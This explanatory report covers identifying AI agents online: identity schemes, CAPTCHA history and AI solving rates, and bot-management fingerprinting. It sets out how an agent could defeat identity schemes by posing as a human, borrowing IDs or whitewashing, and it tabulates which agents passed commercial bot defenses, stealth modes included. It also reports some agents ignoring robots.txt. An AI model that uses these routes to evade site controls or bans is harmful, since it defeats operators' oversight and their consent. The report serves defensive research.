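# What Bot Detection and Sybil Defenses Teach About Identifying AI Agents

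## What is an agent-identity scheme, and how could one be defeated?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or posting, with little step-by-step direction from a person. An agent-identity scheme is any arrangement that lets others verify which agent they are dealing with, who runs it or who answers for it. Such schemes are new, and many exist only as proposals, but the problems they have to solve are older. Website operators have been trying to tell people from programs for more than twenty years, and designers of open networks have been trying for about as long to stop one party from acting under many names.

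Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is an example of what happens without a working agent-identity scheme. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string (text that identifies a browser or program to a website) that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, a district court barred the assistant from the password-protected parts of the site, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order in August and let its ruling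 stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Ten days after that, Amazon began blocking a different agent, Meta's Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon evidently had some other way to recognize Muse, since people who sent it to the store began to see a popup about an unauthorized AI agent.

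Suppose a smaller shop, without Amazon's engineers, bans a purchasing agent for placing and cancelling hundreds of orders. The ban is useful only if the shop can recognize the agent when it returns. It is also unclear whether "the same agent" would mean the same software, the same company behind it, or the same customer.

### What an identity is for

Blocking is the simplest use of an agent's identity. A rate limit caps how many requests one visitor may make in a given time, so it requires a way to tell that two requests come from the same visitor. An agent can build a reputation only if its name lasts long enough to collect a record. After something goes wrong, investigators need to trace the act to the agent, and anyone harmed needs a person or company to hold responsible. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, sort these uses by when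 they matter: an identity lets the other side check whom it is dealing with, lets people attribute actions afterwards, and lets someone step in when a system malfunctions.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical cases that show what a shared identity might add to the tools websites already have. In one, a user's agent gathers recommendations from many online services, then malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading servers. Each service can already revoke the agent's access token and block its network address, but the agent can still move on to a new one. If the agent shows the same ID everywhere, its operator (the company or person that runs it) receives several complaints about one ID and can shut the agent down.

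In the other case, a user sets an agent to making scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents to share the work. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID in its call records. Each of those IDs links to the original agent's ID, which the police can use to find the user. Chan and colleagues say the police could probably trace the calls through network addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. They also concede that a scammer could choose an operator that issues no IDs, or run the agents at home. They suggest that the phone company could refuse service to agents without IDs, but this works only if the company can tell that a caller is an agent.

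### The proposal in *IDs for AI Systems*

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with a particular user and interaction history. Even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. In the simplest version, the identifier has one part that all instances of the system share and another that is unique to the instance.

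Attributes are any information that could be relevant to the instance. For a first implementation, the paper suggests including a system card (the developer's document on what the system can do and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents, and links to the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single airplane and lets an inspector look up its maintenance history.

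A relying party, meaning the website, service or other agent that must decide whether to accept an ID, needs four things to be true before the ID tells it anything. The ID must arrive as its author wrote it, the named author must really have written it, it must belong to the instance that shows it, and the author must deserve trust. Three threats follow from the first three conditions:

- Tampering: an attacker alters the ID on its way to the relying party. The encryption that already protects most web traffic deals with this.
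- ID spoofing: an attacker writes an ID and passes it off as the work of someone else, such as a reputable operator. The remedy is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check.
- Instance spoofing: an attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to an instance of the attacker's own. Here the authors point to standards that bind a record of origin to a piece of content, which could tie an ID to each output of the instance.

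The paper sets aside the fourth condition and whether the attributes are accurate, so a verifiable ID can still contain an outdated system card or an incomplete incident record. More important for what follows, every threat on the list involves an agent that shows an ID. The list doesn't cover an agent that shows no ID, or one that shows a new and genuine ID.

The paper advises services to keep admitting agents that show no ID. It would reserve firm requirements for settings where an agent can do a lot of damage, such as moving large sums or contacting people, and use milder pressure elsewhere, such as a lower rate limit for visitors without an ID. One reason is privacy, since others could track an ID from site to site as advertisers track cookies. Another is fairness to people who run agents on their own machines and have no operator to issue them an ID. For those people the paper suggests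 something like Let's Encrypt, the service that automated the issuing of security certificates to websites. The paper does not pursue a problem with this idea, which is that a service that gives an ID to anyone who asks will also give a second one to someone whose first was banned.

Chan and colleagues also propose a use for IDs on sites that rely on CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to admit people and keep programs out. If agents come to do ordinary errands such as searching the web or opening accounts, a site could let an agent skip the CAPTCHA if it shows an ID, and could require an ID from any visitor that fails the test. An agent's operator has a reason to accept this arrangement only while CAPTCHAs are hard for the agent, because an agent that can pass the test gets in without an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore describe CAPTCHA-like methods as an interim option until there is a more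 reliable way to show that a visitor is a person.

### What an identity can attach to

The shop that wants to ban an agent has to choose what to ban. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn that people confuse several kinds of identity and end up with unsuitable solutions. They distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (a model plus its standing instructions, tools and credentials), the particular process running on a machine, and the authority that a person or organization has delegated. For bans, it helps to reorganize this list by who or what each ban would cover.

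| The identity attaches to | A ban covers | The banned party returns by |
|---|---|---|
| A key (a secret that signs requests or opens an account) | Everything that uses the key | Getting a new key |
| The operator | All of the operator's agents and customers | Moving to another operator or founding one |
| The user for whom the agent acts | Every agent acting for that person | Using someone else's identity |
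| The model | Everyone who uses the model | Switching models |
| A running instance | One session | Starting another session |

The more precise identities in this table are easier to shed. Banning an instance harms no bystanders but achieves almost nothing. Links between instances are also fragile, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a user can manually copy the text of an old session into a new one without leaving a link. A ban on a model is harder to evade, but it punishes every well-behaved user of that model. Copies are also hard to count, since anyone who holds a model's weights (the learned values that make up the model) can run it many times over. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no scheme can enforce the uniqueness of an instance unless it ties the instance to particular hardware. Keys have a different weakness, which is that many agents may share one key. According to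 the same report, 45.6 percent of organizations run their agents on shared access keys.

A scheme can also identify who is behind an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term identity binding for authenticating a legal identity, such as that of a person or a corporation, and then linking it to an agent or the agent's actions. License plates do this for cars. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for good cause, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or the agent could reveal only that some real person is responsible for it. Binding lets a ban apply to a lasting identity. But stolen records could expose users, and the loss of anonymity could deter whistleblowers, so the paper does not recommend binding for every use of agents.

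In law, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "thin" identity, which links an agent's actions to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which establishes which agent acted and allows it to be found again as a lasting unit with coherent goals. The paper argues that the law will need both, because the human may be bankrupt, abroad or unable to foresee what the agent would do. Thick identity is much harder to establish, since agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. Thin identity would mostly be enough for the shop, which needs to keep out the party that caused the trouble, whatever software that party uses. But thin identity can also be evaded. The paper claims that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. It offers no measurement for that figure, though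 it is hard to dispute that starting an instance is easier.

The Ninth Circuit also had to pick a level. It held that when Comet's assistant visits Amazon, the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the requests come from the user's own browser and never directly from Perplexity's servers. The ruling interprets only anti-hacking law, and Ropes & Gray note that it leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Still, it attributes the access to the customer, whom Amazon presumably does not want to ban.

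### Three ways to defeat a scheme

Suppose the shop has adopted a scheme and banned the agent that kept cancelling orders. The agent, or whoever runs it, can get back in by posing as a human, by impersonating an agent the shop trusts, or by using new identities.

An agent can avoid the scheme altogether by posing as a human. An undeclared agent presents itself as an ordinary browser or person, so it needs no forged ID and loses only the privileges that the site reserves for identified agents. Bengio and colleagues describe compliance with identification norms as uneven, and mention popular agent systems that disregard robots.txt, the file in which a site asks automated visitors to stay out of certain pages. CAPTCHAs were the first widespread defense against programs that pass for people. Bot management services, which came later, score each visit as human or automated from network, browser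 and behavioral signals, whether or not the visitor cooperates.

The 2024 threat list covers impersonation. This includes both kinds of spoofing, and also tampering when an attacker edits an ID to hide a bad record. Borrowing an ID has the same effect, even though the owner consents. Chan and colleagues expect owners to be wary of lending, since the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. But they see no good way to stop an agent with a clean ID from buying goods and passing them on, a problem they compare to adults buying alcohol for minors. Websites and their bot-management services first encountered impersonation from fake search-engine crawlers. A site that wants to appear in search results lets the real crawler in, and any other program can claim the same access by copying the crawler's user-agent string. Signed requests are the modern defense, and Web Bot Auth, a protocol now being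 standardized, would have agents sign the requests they send to websites.

The last route uses valid identities. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities that others take for separate parties, for example to swing an online vote. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which one person generated synthetic music and streamed it from multiple fake accounts, a fraud that cost Spotify millions of dollars. The first defenses against these tactics were built for peer-to-peer networks and online reputation systems. In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities cannot, under realistic conditions, rule out Sybil attacks. Some researchers now hope to limit the supply of identities with personhood credentials, which would show that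 a holder is a real person without revealing which one.

A defense against one of these routes does little to block the others. A signature shows which key was used to sign a request, but a key made this morning produces as valid a signature as one with a five-year record, and an undeclared agent doesn't sign its requests. Whoever runs the banned agent will therefore look for the easiest route still open. If the shop admits only people and signed agents, the agent can pretend to be a person. If the shop gets good at detecting this, the operator can get a new ID, and if new IDs are hard to get, someone with a clean record may be willing to lend one.

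## Why did CAPTCHAs stop separating people from machines?

The oldest obstacle to a program posing as a person is the CAPTCHA, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. In the classic version, a visitor had to type out a distorted word before opening an account. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) develops the theory behind the test and gives an example of why websites wanted one. In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote one for theirs. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

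### A test built on what programs cannot do yet

Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people pass because, as von Ahn and colleagues point out, the human brain is itself a program that passes it. They therefore borrowed an approach from cryptography. Cryptographers show that breaking a code would require solving a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently, such as factoring a very large number. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced the mathematical problem with an unsolved problem in AI.

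Under the formal definition of a CAPTCHA, most people must be able to pass the test, meaning that at least a fraction α of the population succeeds with a probability above β. The test must also be tied to a hard AI problem, so that any program that passed more often than some threshold η could be used to solve the problem. A problem is hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. The attacker may know everything about the test except the random numbers used to generate each puzzle, so a site can't rely on a secret stock of pictures.

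Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation. If the CAPTCHA works, websites can tell people from programs, and if someone breaks it, they have solved a useful AI problem. But the protection is temporary because the same definition refers to current programs and current expert opinion. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually.

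Cryptographers can respond to stronger attackers with longer keys. AI problems have no equivalent, so von Ahn and colleagues proposed repetition. If the best program passes one time in ten, a site that makes every visitor pass twice cuts the program's chance to one in a hundred. In principle this works with any gap between the success rates of people and programs, but the number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of that gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many rounds.

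Requiring several passes in a row blocks more programs, but it also turns away more people, because people sometimes fail too. Suppose people pass a puzzle 93 percent of the time and a program passes it 61 percent of the time, which is close to figures researchers reported in 2025 from two different tests. A site that required three passes in a row would still admit the program 23 percent of the time and would turn away 20 percent of people. If programs did better than people, requiring more passes would favor the programs.

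There was reason to think temporary protection might be enough. A visitor has to solve a CAPTCHA within a short time, so a program written next year can't change the result of a poll held today, and a site can switch to a new kind of puzzle when an old one fails.

### Paying people to solve the puzzles

The first cheap way around CAPTCHAs was to pay people to solve them, which required no progress in AI. Spammers' software forwarded each puzzle to a low-paid worker, who typed in the answer. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this market by buying solutions from eight services over about five months and by signing up as workers.

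The solving services charged $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. All but one of them got 86 to 89 percent of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Workers earned as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, but by 2010 $0.75 was common, as recruitment shifted from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The researchers estimated that the industry could solve around a million puzzles a day.

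Software solvers existed too, but they were a poor investment. The owner of one solving service, who had tried automation, called it "a big waste of time." Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that costs $10,000 to write and gets 30 percent of its answers right. Its owner would have to run it more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than workers paid $0.50 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Programs rarely lasted that long, because a careful site could detect one from a change in the overall pass rate and switch to a new puzzle, forcing the programmer to start again.

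The CAPTCHAs of 2010 mostly still worked by the standard of 2003, because the usual way to pass one was to have a person solve it. But that person was no longer the visitor. A site can tell from a correct answer that someone read the image, but not who will use the account. Any check that a visitor can forward to someone else has this weakness. Agent-identity schemes have a similar one when the owner of a clean ID lends it out.

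### How programs caught up

Distorted text was the first kind of puzzle to fail. By 2014 automated tools could read it with over 99 percent accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023). The paid workers of 2010 had scored below 90 percent on their mix of text puzzles, so programs were probably already better than people at the original test. CAPTCHA vendors moved on to photographs, in which the visitor clicks every square containing, say, a traffic light, and then to small games such as turning an object the right way up.

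Researchers trained programs to solve these as well, but a program trained on one type of puzzle was useless against the next, so the economics of 2010 still held. General-purpose AI models changed that. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a solver called Halligan on such models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, without training it on particular CAPTCHAs. Halligan solved 1,577 (60.7 percent) of 2,600 test puzzles, which covered 26 types from commercial services and popular websites. They also ran it inside human solving services for 30 days, where it solved an average of 70.6 percent of puzzles it had not seen before.

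Halligan was about as fast as a person. It took a median of 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to enter it, while people take between 3.1 and 42 seconds depending on the puzzle, according to the results published with *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*. More than a quarter of its failures were near misses, such as a slider that stopped a few pixels short or a count that was off by one. An attacker no longer needs a new program when a site switches puzzles, although the new puzzle may still be hard for the models.

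*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people were still well ahead of AI agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0 percent, while people solved 93.3 percent. This lead shrank quickly. In February 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one of these types, in which the visitor picks out an animal. The team also reported that leading models solved 80 to 90 percent of the puzzles of another type, a grid game called Bingo.

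The same team then designed 27 new CAPTCHA types in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), based on tasks that agents do badly, such as combining information that appears over several steps. Leading agents solved fewer than one in ten of these. This shows that designers can still find puzzles that people solve and agents don't. But the team tested candidate types on AI models and kept the ones the models failed, so low scores for models of that generation were partly a result of this selection.

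### Why the test results disagree

Published pass rates for leading models range from under 10 percent to 90 percent, and much of the spread comes from the choice of puzzles. *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 of the Open CaptchaWorld puzzle types. GPT-5 did best, at about 60 percent. The models were good at recognizing objects, but they averaged below 20 percent on six types, including adding up dice and clicking icons in order. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) found that agents still had the most trouble with exact counting, continuous geometry and ordered actions. Agents will therefore score poorly on a benchmark with many puzzles of these kinds.

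Benchmarks also tend to count every CAPTCHA type equally, although some are far more common on the web. To correct for this, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites and weighted each type by how often a simulated visitor following links would encounter it. A small model they trained for the purpose had a weighted pass rate 9.4% higher than the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

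The software around a model can matter more than the model. *Reasoning Under Vision* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial models solved about 21.9 percent of the study's puzzles when asked directly, while an agent the researchers built from the same sort of model solved 83.9 percent.

Time limits and retries also affect how often agents pass CAPTCHAs. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports a test of three agents on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, with each told to try up to five puzzles per trial. Its publisher, Roundtable, is building proof-of-human checks and so has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs are weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 percent and GPT-5 28 percent, largely because GPT-5 reasoned for so long that puzzles expired. The agents solved single puzzles much less often. Claude solved 47.1 percent of the simplest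 grids and none of the grids in which one object could spread over several squares.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, varied some of these conditions one at a time. In June 2026 they published results for eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. They used clean pages, pages with distracting content and harder versions of the puzzles. In a further version, a right answer counted only if the clicks and drags that led to it fitted a plausible way of solving the puzzle. The pass rates of the five strongest models were:

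| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, since only five kinds of puzzle had harder versions and only eight had process checks, but the effect of the process check is too large for this to explain. On the same eight kinds of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88.0 percent without the check and 23.8 percent with it. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5 percent of the slider puzzles on clean pages and none when the drag itself was checked.

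Newer models do far better on process-checked puzzles. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on nine kinds of them. With the same agent software, GPT-5.4 passed 11.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 66.7 percent. With the researchers' own software, GPT-5.5 reached 80.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 75.6 percent. Most published failures come from models older than these, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

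Small models can catch up with commercial ones through training. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with nine billion parameters. Before training, it solved 11.4 percent of the test puzzles. Its main problem was failing to submit an answer, which happened in about four cases out of five and had little to do with vision. After training, it solved 71.7 percent, slightly more than any of the three commercial models tested (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4), which scored between 49.4 and 69.2 percent. People still had a clear lead at 94.1 percent, but that lead alone isn't enough to keep programs off a site.

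### The price of a pass

An attacker's program doesn't have to be as good as a person, because it can usually try again. If it passes a fraction p of puzzles and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one pass in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At Halligan's pass rate of 60.7 percent, all three tries fail about 6 percent of the time (0.393³), so the program gets in about 94 percent of the time. Motoyama and colleagues found that many forums blocked a network address after five to seven failures, which would allow three tries.

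Real tries are not fully independent, since a program that fails one puzzle will often fail the next one like it. Suppose a program always solves half of a site's puzzle types and solves the other half 21.4 percent of the time. Its average is still 60.7 percent. But if the site keeps showing the same type after a failure, the program solves a puzzle within three tries only 76 percent of the time.

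Zhang and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. At one stage of training, their model solved 70.5 percent of puzzles on the first try. If tries were independent, at least one of five would succeed 99.8 percent of the time, but five tries at the same puzzle succeeded 86.0 percent of the time. Picking a new puzzle type at random after each failure would bring the success rate closer to 99.8 percent, so a site can make retries less useful by repeating the types that programs find hard.

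If tries are unlimited, a program that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p tries per pass on average, or about 1.65 at Halligan's rate, and each pass costs 1/p times the price of a try. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents per successful solve on the types that models handle well, and ten to a hundred times as much on the hard ones. Human solvers were cheaper, at 0.1 to 2 cents per answer in 2010. *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*, from the security company F5, whose staff tried the work, puts a solver's earnings at roughly $0.0004 per puzzle, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

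Such a price keeps attackers out only if it exceeds what they can earn from an account. Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate that one spam email brings in about $0.00001. A spammer who paid a tenth of a cent to get past the CAPTCHA on a webmail account would break even after 100 messages, but one who paid 10 cents would need 10,000. Gmail accounts typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market. A seller could make a profit at that price by hiring people at $1 per thousand puzzles, but would lose heavily with a model that cost $100 per thousand.

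The cost matters little to someone who needs only one account. If a shop bans a purchasing agent and its operator needs a new account, even 10 cents is presumably less than the operator hopes to make on a single order.

*Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, also treats the CAPTCHA as a fee, of about $0.002, and asks whether a fee that small deters enough bad behavior. Motoyama and colleagues thought it could, as a first filter. They thought a site should rely on CAPTCHAs until an attacker would break even, then turn to checks that cost everyone more. Google was already doing something similar by asking for confirmation by text message after several sign-ups from one address. Motoyama's team heard anecdotally that Gmail accounts had since become hard to buy at any price.

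Thinking of a CAPTCHA as a fee also helps in judging vendors' claims. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, claims that its tests remain highly effective against bots and AI agents. It says that it discards or changes any puzzle that programs start to solve too often, and that attack volume regularly falls by 70 to 90 percent on sites that adopt its enterprise service. hCaptcha doesn't explain how it counts attacks. Even if its figures are accurate, a higher price would have the same effect, since attackers with thin margins would leave and the rest would pay. hCaptcha itself names raising attackers' costs as one purpose of its tests.

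*IDs for AI Systems* proposes letting agents with an ID skip the CAPTCHA. The low price of solving CAPTCHAs also weakens this proposal, because an agent that can already pass one would save only some seconds and perhaps a few cents by showing an ID.

### What the tests cost people

CAPTCHAs also burden legitimate visitors, mostly by taking up their time. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old on average.

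In a separate study of abandonment, between 18 and 45 percent of participants gave up after seeing the first CAPTCHA, depending on the pay and on how the researchers had described the task. Participants who believed they were testing account forms were 120 percent more likely to quit than those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. The first group was closer to ordinary customers, so a shop that uses CAPTCHAs might lose many sales, although a shopper who wants a product may be more patient than a paid participant.

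Some people cannot pass at all. The 2003 definition allows for this because it requires only that a fraction α of the population can pass. Von Ahn and colleagues mention color-blind people, who may fail any test that depends on telling colors apart. Blind people cannot solve picture puzzles and need an alternative, such as the audio versions that were becoming common by 2010.

Puzzles that resist AI models may make this worse. Wang and colleagues advise sites to ask for precise clicks, counts of small objects and actions in a set order. They add that the scenes should not be too crowded for people, but someone with a tremor or poor eyesight would presumably still struggle with these tasks. The human scores in benchmarks are weak evidence of how such people would do. The 94.1 percent in *CaptchaArena*, for example, comes from two annotators. A person who can't solve the puzzles has a good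 reason to send an agent instead, and the site can't use a CAPTCHA to tell that agent from a spammer's.

### From puzzles to invisible scoring

Once programs could find the right answers, vendors began to look at how visitors arrived at them. When Searles and colleagues inspected 200 popular websites, they found Google's reCAPTCHA on 68. Visitors click a box while the service analyzes their behavior, and some then get a picture puzzle. Slider puzzles, on 14 of the sites, checked the timing of the drag as well as the final position. Another 12 sites had CAPTCHA code in their pages but showed no puzzle. hCaptcha says most visitors its paid services evaluate now notice nothing.

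Invisible scoring is easier on people, and it can catch an agent that knows the answer. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* tested GPT-5.5 with standard agent software on 90 process-checked puzzles, and on 13 of them the agent gave the right answer but still failed the check. But invisible scoring abandons much of the theory of 2003. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted the test's code to be public, with only the random numbers hidden. A scoring service has to keep its signals secret, because an agent that knew them could try to imitate them. Invisible scoring also isn't tied to a hard AI problem, since there is no comparable reason to believe that current programs can't move a mouse like a person.

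## Can bot-management services recognize AI agents that do not declare themselves?

Bot-management services invisibly score a whole visit instead of a single puzzle, and the website uses the score to admit, challenge or block the visitor. Engineers call the traces that these services score a fingerprint, because the traces can distinguish a client that does nothing to identify itself.

The security company Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7 percent of the legitimate agent sessions it observed from July to September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Some of those agents may have given a name that Arkose couldn't verify, so the share of sessions with undeclared agents may be lower.

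### What the connection shows

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested the technical signals layer by layer. Between January and May 2026, they ran honeypot websites, which exist only to record visitors, behind different defenses. They sent six ordinary scraping and automation programs and six AI agents to these sites. In most of the tests, an agent succeeded if it filled in a short form and included a code that the page generated for that visit.

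The weakest signals depend on the visitor's honesty. A robots.txt file measures nothing about the visitor, and a visitor can write anything in its user-agent string. These two defenses stopped one of the 12 tools, a scraper called Scrapy that obeys robots.txt by default.

An agent that works inside an ordinary browser doesn't need a false user-agent string, because its true one looks like any other customer's. Google has built such an agent into Chrome, and Worley (2026) notes in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working* that it reached paying subscribers in the United States in January. A false string can give an agent away, because browsers report their version in more than one place. Fayolle and colleagues caught an agent called Crawl4AI because its user-agent string gave an older browser version than the one it was running.

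An IP address shows which network a request comes from, and reputation services label addresses that belong to data centers or have a history of abuse. These labels work against agents that run in the cloud and don't hide it. In the honeypot test, 88 percent of ChatGPT Agent's addresses had the data-center label. Skyvern, another cloud agent, arrived from 34 networks, and only about 1 percent of its addresses had the label, because its operator routes visits through home internet connections. An agent on a customer's own computer uses the customer's address, so a site that blocks the address blocks the customer too. An address with a good reputation can also get an obvious bot admitted. One of Cloudflare's free defenses admitted simple scrapers that openly named themselves, apparently because they connected from a university.

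The next signal comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A browser starts an encrypted connection by sending an unencrypted message, called the Client Hello, that lists the encryption methods and TLS extensions it supports. This list varies with the software. JA4, a widely used fingerprinting method, condenses it into a short code that a site can compare with the codes of known programs. Chrome shuffles the order of its TLS extensions, so JA4 sorts them before computing the code, as Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whose Agent Are You?*.

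JA4 can expose a crude scraper that claims to be Chrome, since its Client Hello won't match Chrome's. But the code identifies the software, not who is using it. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had the same codes as the researchers' own visits in Chrome. Codes also change when browsers update, and programmers have published software that imitates other programs' Client Hello messages. Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers that named the right tool only 45 percent of the time with JA4 alone, 60 percent with IP data alone, and 81 percent with both.

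### What the browser shows

A web page can run a script that reads the browser's screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and similar details. Each of these is common, but the combination is often rare. ChatGPT Agent stood out because it reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a separate study, recorded the same pair of values.

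An operator can change these details by moving to other machines or by making the browser report false values, but it is hard to make the false values consistent with each other. Crawl4AI's stealth mode, which is meant to make it harder to detect, reported a nonstandard value for one setting.

The classifier identified the right tool 93.1 percent of the time from browser details alone and 99.3 percent of the time with all the layers. This shows that the agents left distinct traces on the machines in the study. It is weaker evidence about unknown visitors on the open web, because the human visitors were the researchers on two Linux laptops, and the test visits came from the same few setups as the training visits.

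Some sites also use proof-of-work, which tests only whether a visitor is willing to use computing power. Anubis, an open-source tool, makes each browser complete a calculation before it can see the page. A crawler that reads millions of pages has to repeat this work many times, but an agent that buys one item does it only once. Every AI agent in the honeypot test got past Anubis, which stopped only the three simplest scrapers because they can't run the script that does the calculation.

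### Which agents got through

The other defenses did better. reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, while Prosopo shows a CAPTCHA to suspicious visitors. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser in the background. The table's last column covers two free Cloudflare features, one that challenges suspected bots and one that blocks known AI crawlers.

| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Turnstile | Cloudflare bot blocking |
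|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome (Sonnet 4.5) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Stopped | Passed |
| Browser Use | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, stealth mode | Stopped | Stopped | Passed | Stopped |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Stopped |
| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Passed |
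| Skyvern | Stopped | Timed out | Passed | Passed |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome also passed two sites that combined several defenses. Both agents ran on the researchers' own computers, in ordinary copies of Chrome.

Stealth modes mostly backfired. Crawl4AI's stealth mode got past Cloudflare's bot blocking but failed two checks that Crawl4AI had passed without it. Browser Use's stealth mode also failed two checks that its normal cloud mode had passed, but this may have been because the stealth traffic came from data-center addresses with a bad reputation, while the normal mode used home connections. Crawl4AI's "undetected" mode did better, passing both Turnstile and the bot blocking.

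Fayolle and colleagues could tell every agent from a person, yet commercial defenses let some of the agents through. One likely reason is that the researchers had labeled examples of each agent to train on. A commercial service also has to avoid blocking its clients' customers, so it probably ignores many weak signs of automation.

### How agents move, type and scroll

An agent in a customer's own browser shares the customer's IP address, TLS fingerprint and most browser details, so a bot-management service has to recognize it by how it behaves on the page. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website that recorded this behavior and had seven agents book flights, shop and reply in a forum. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Each made 1,000 visits in total. For comparison,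 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 sessions.

The agents clicked on targets by jumping the pointer straight to them, without moving it across the page. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms, and Claude usually filled in fields without pressing any keys. The other three pressed keys, but on average only 1 to 10 milliseconds apart. The students typed much more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. The agents' scrolling was also jerky, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther than the students. It also sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut.

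The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioral features from each visit and trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to label visits as human or as one of the seven agents. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that group that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. FP-Agent scored 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behavioral features alone, and 1.0 with both.

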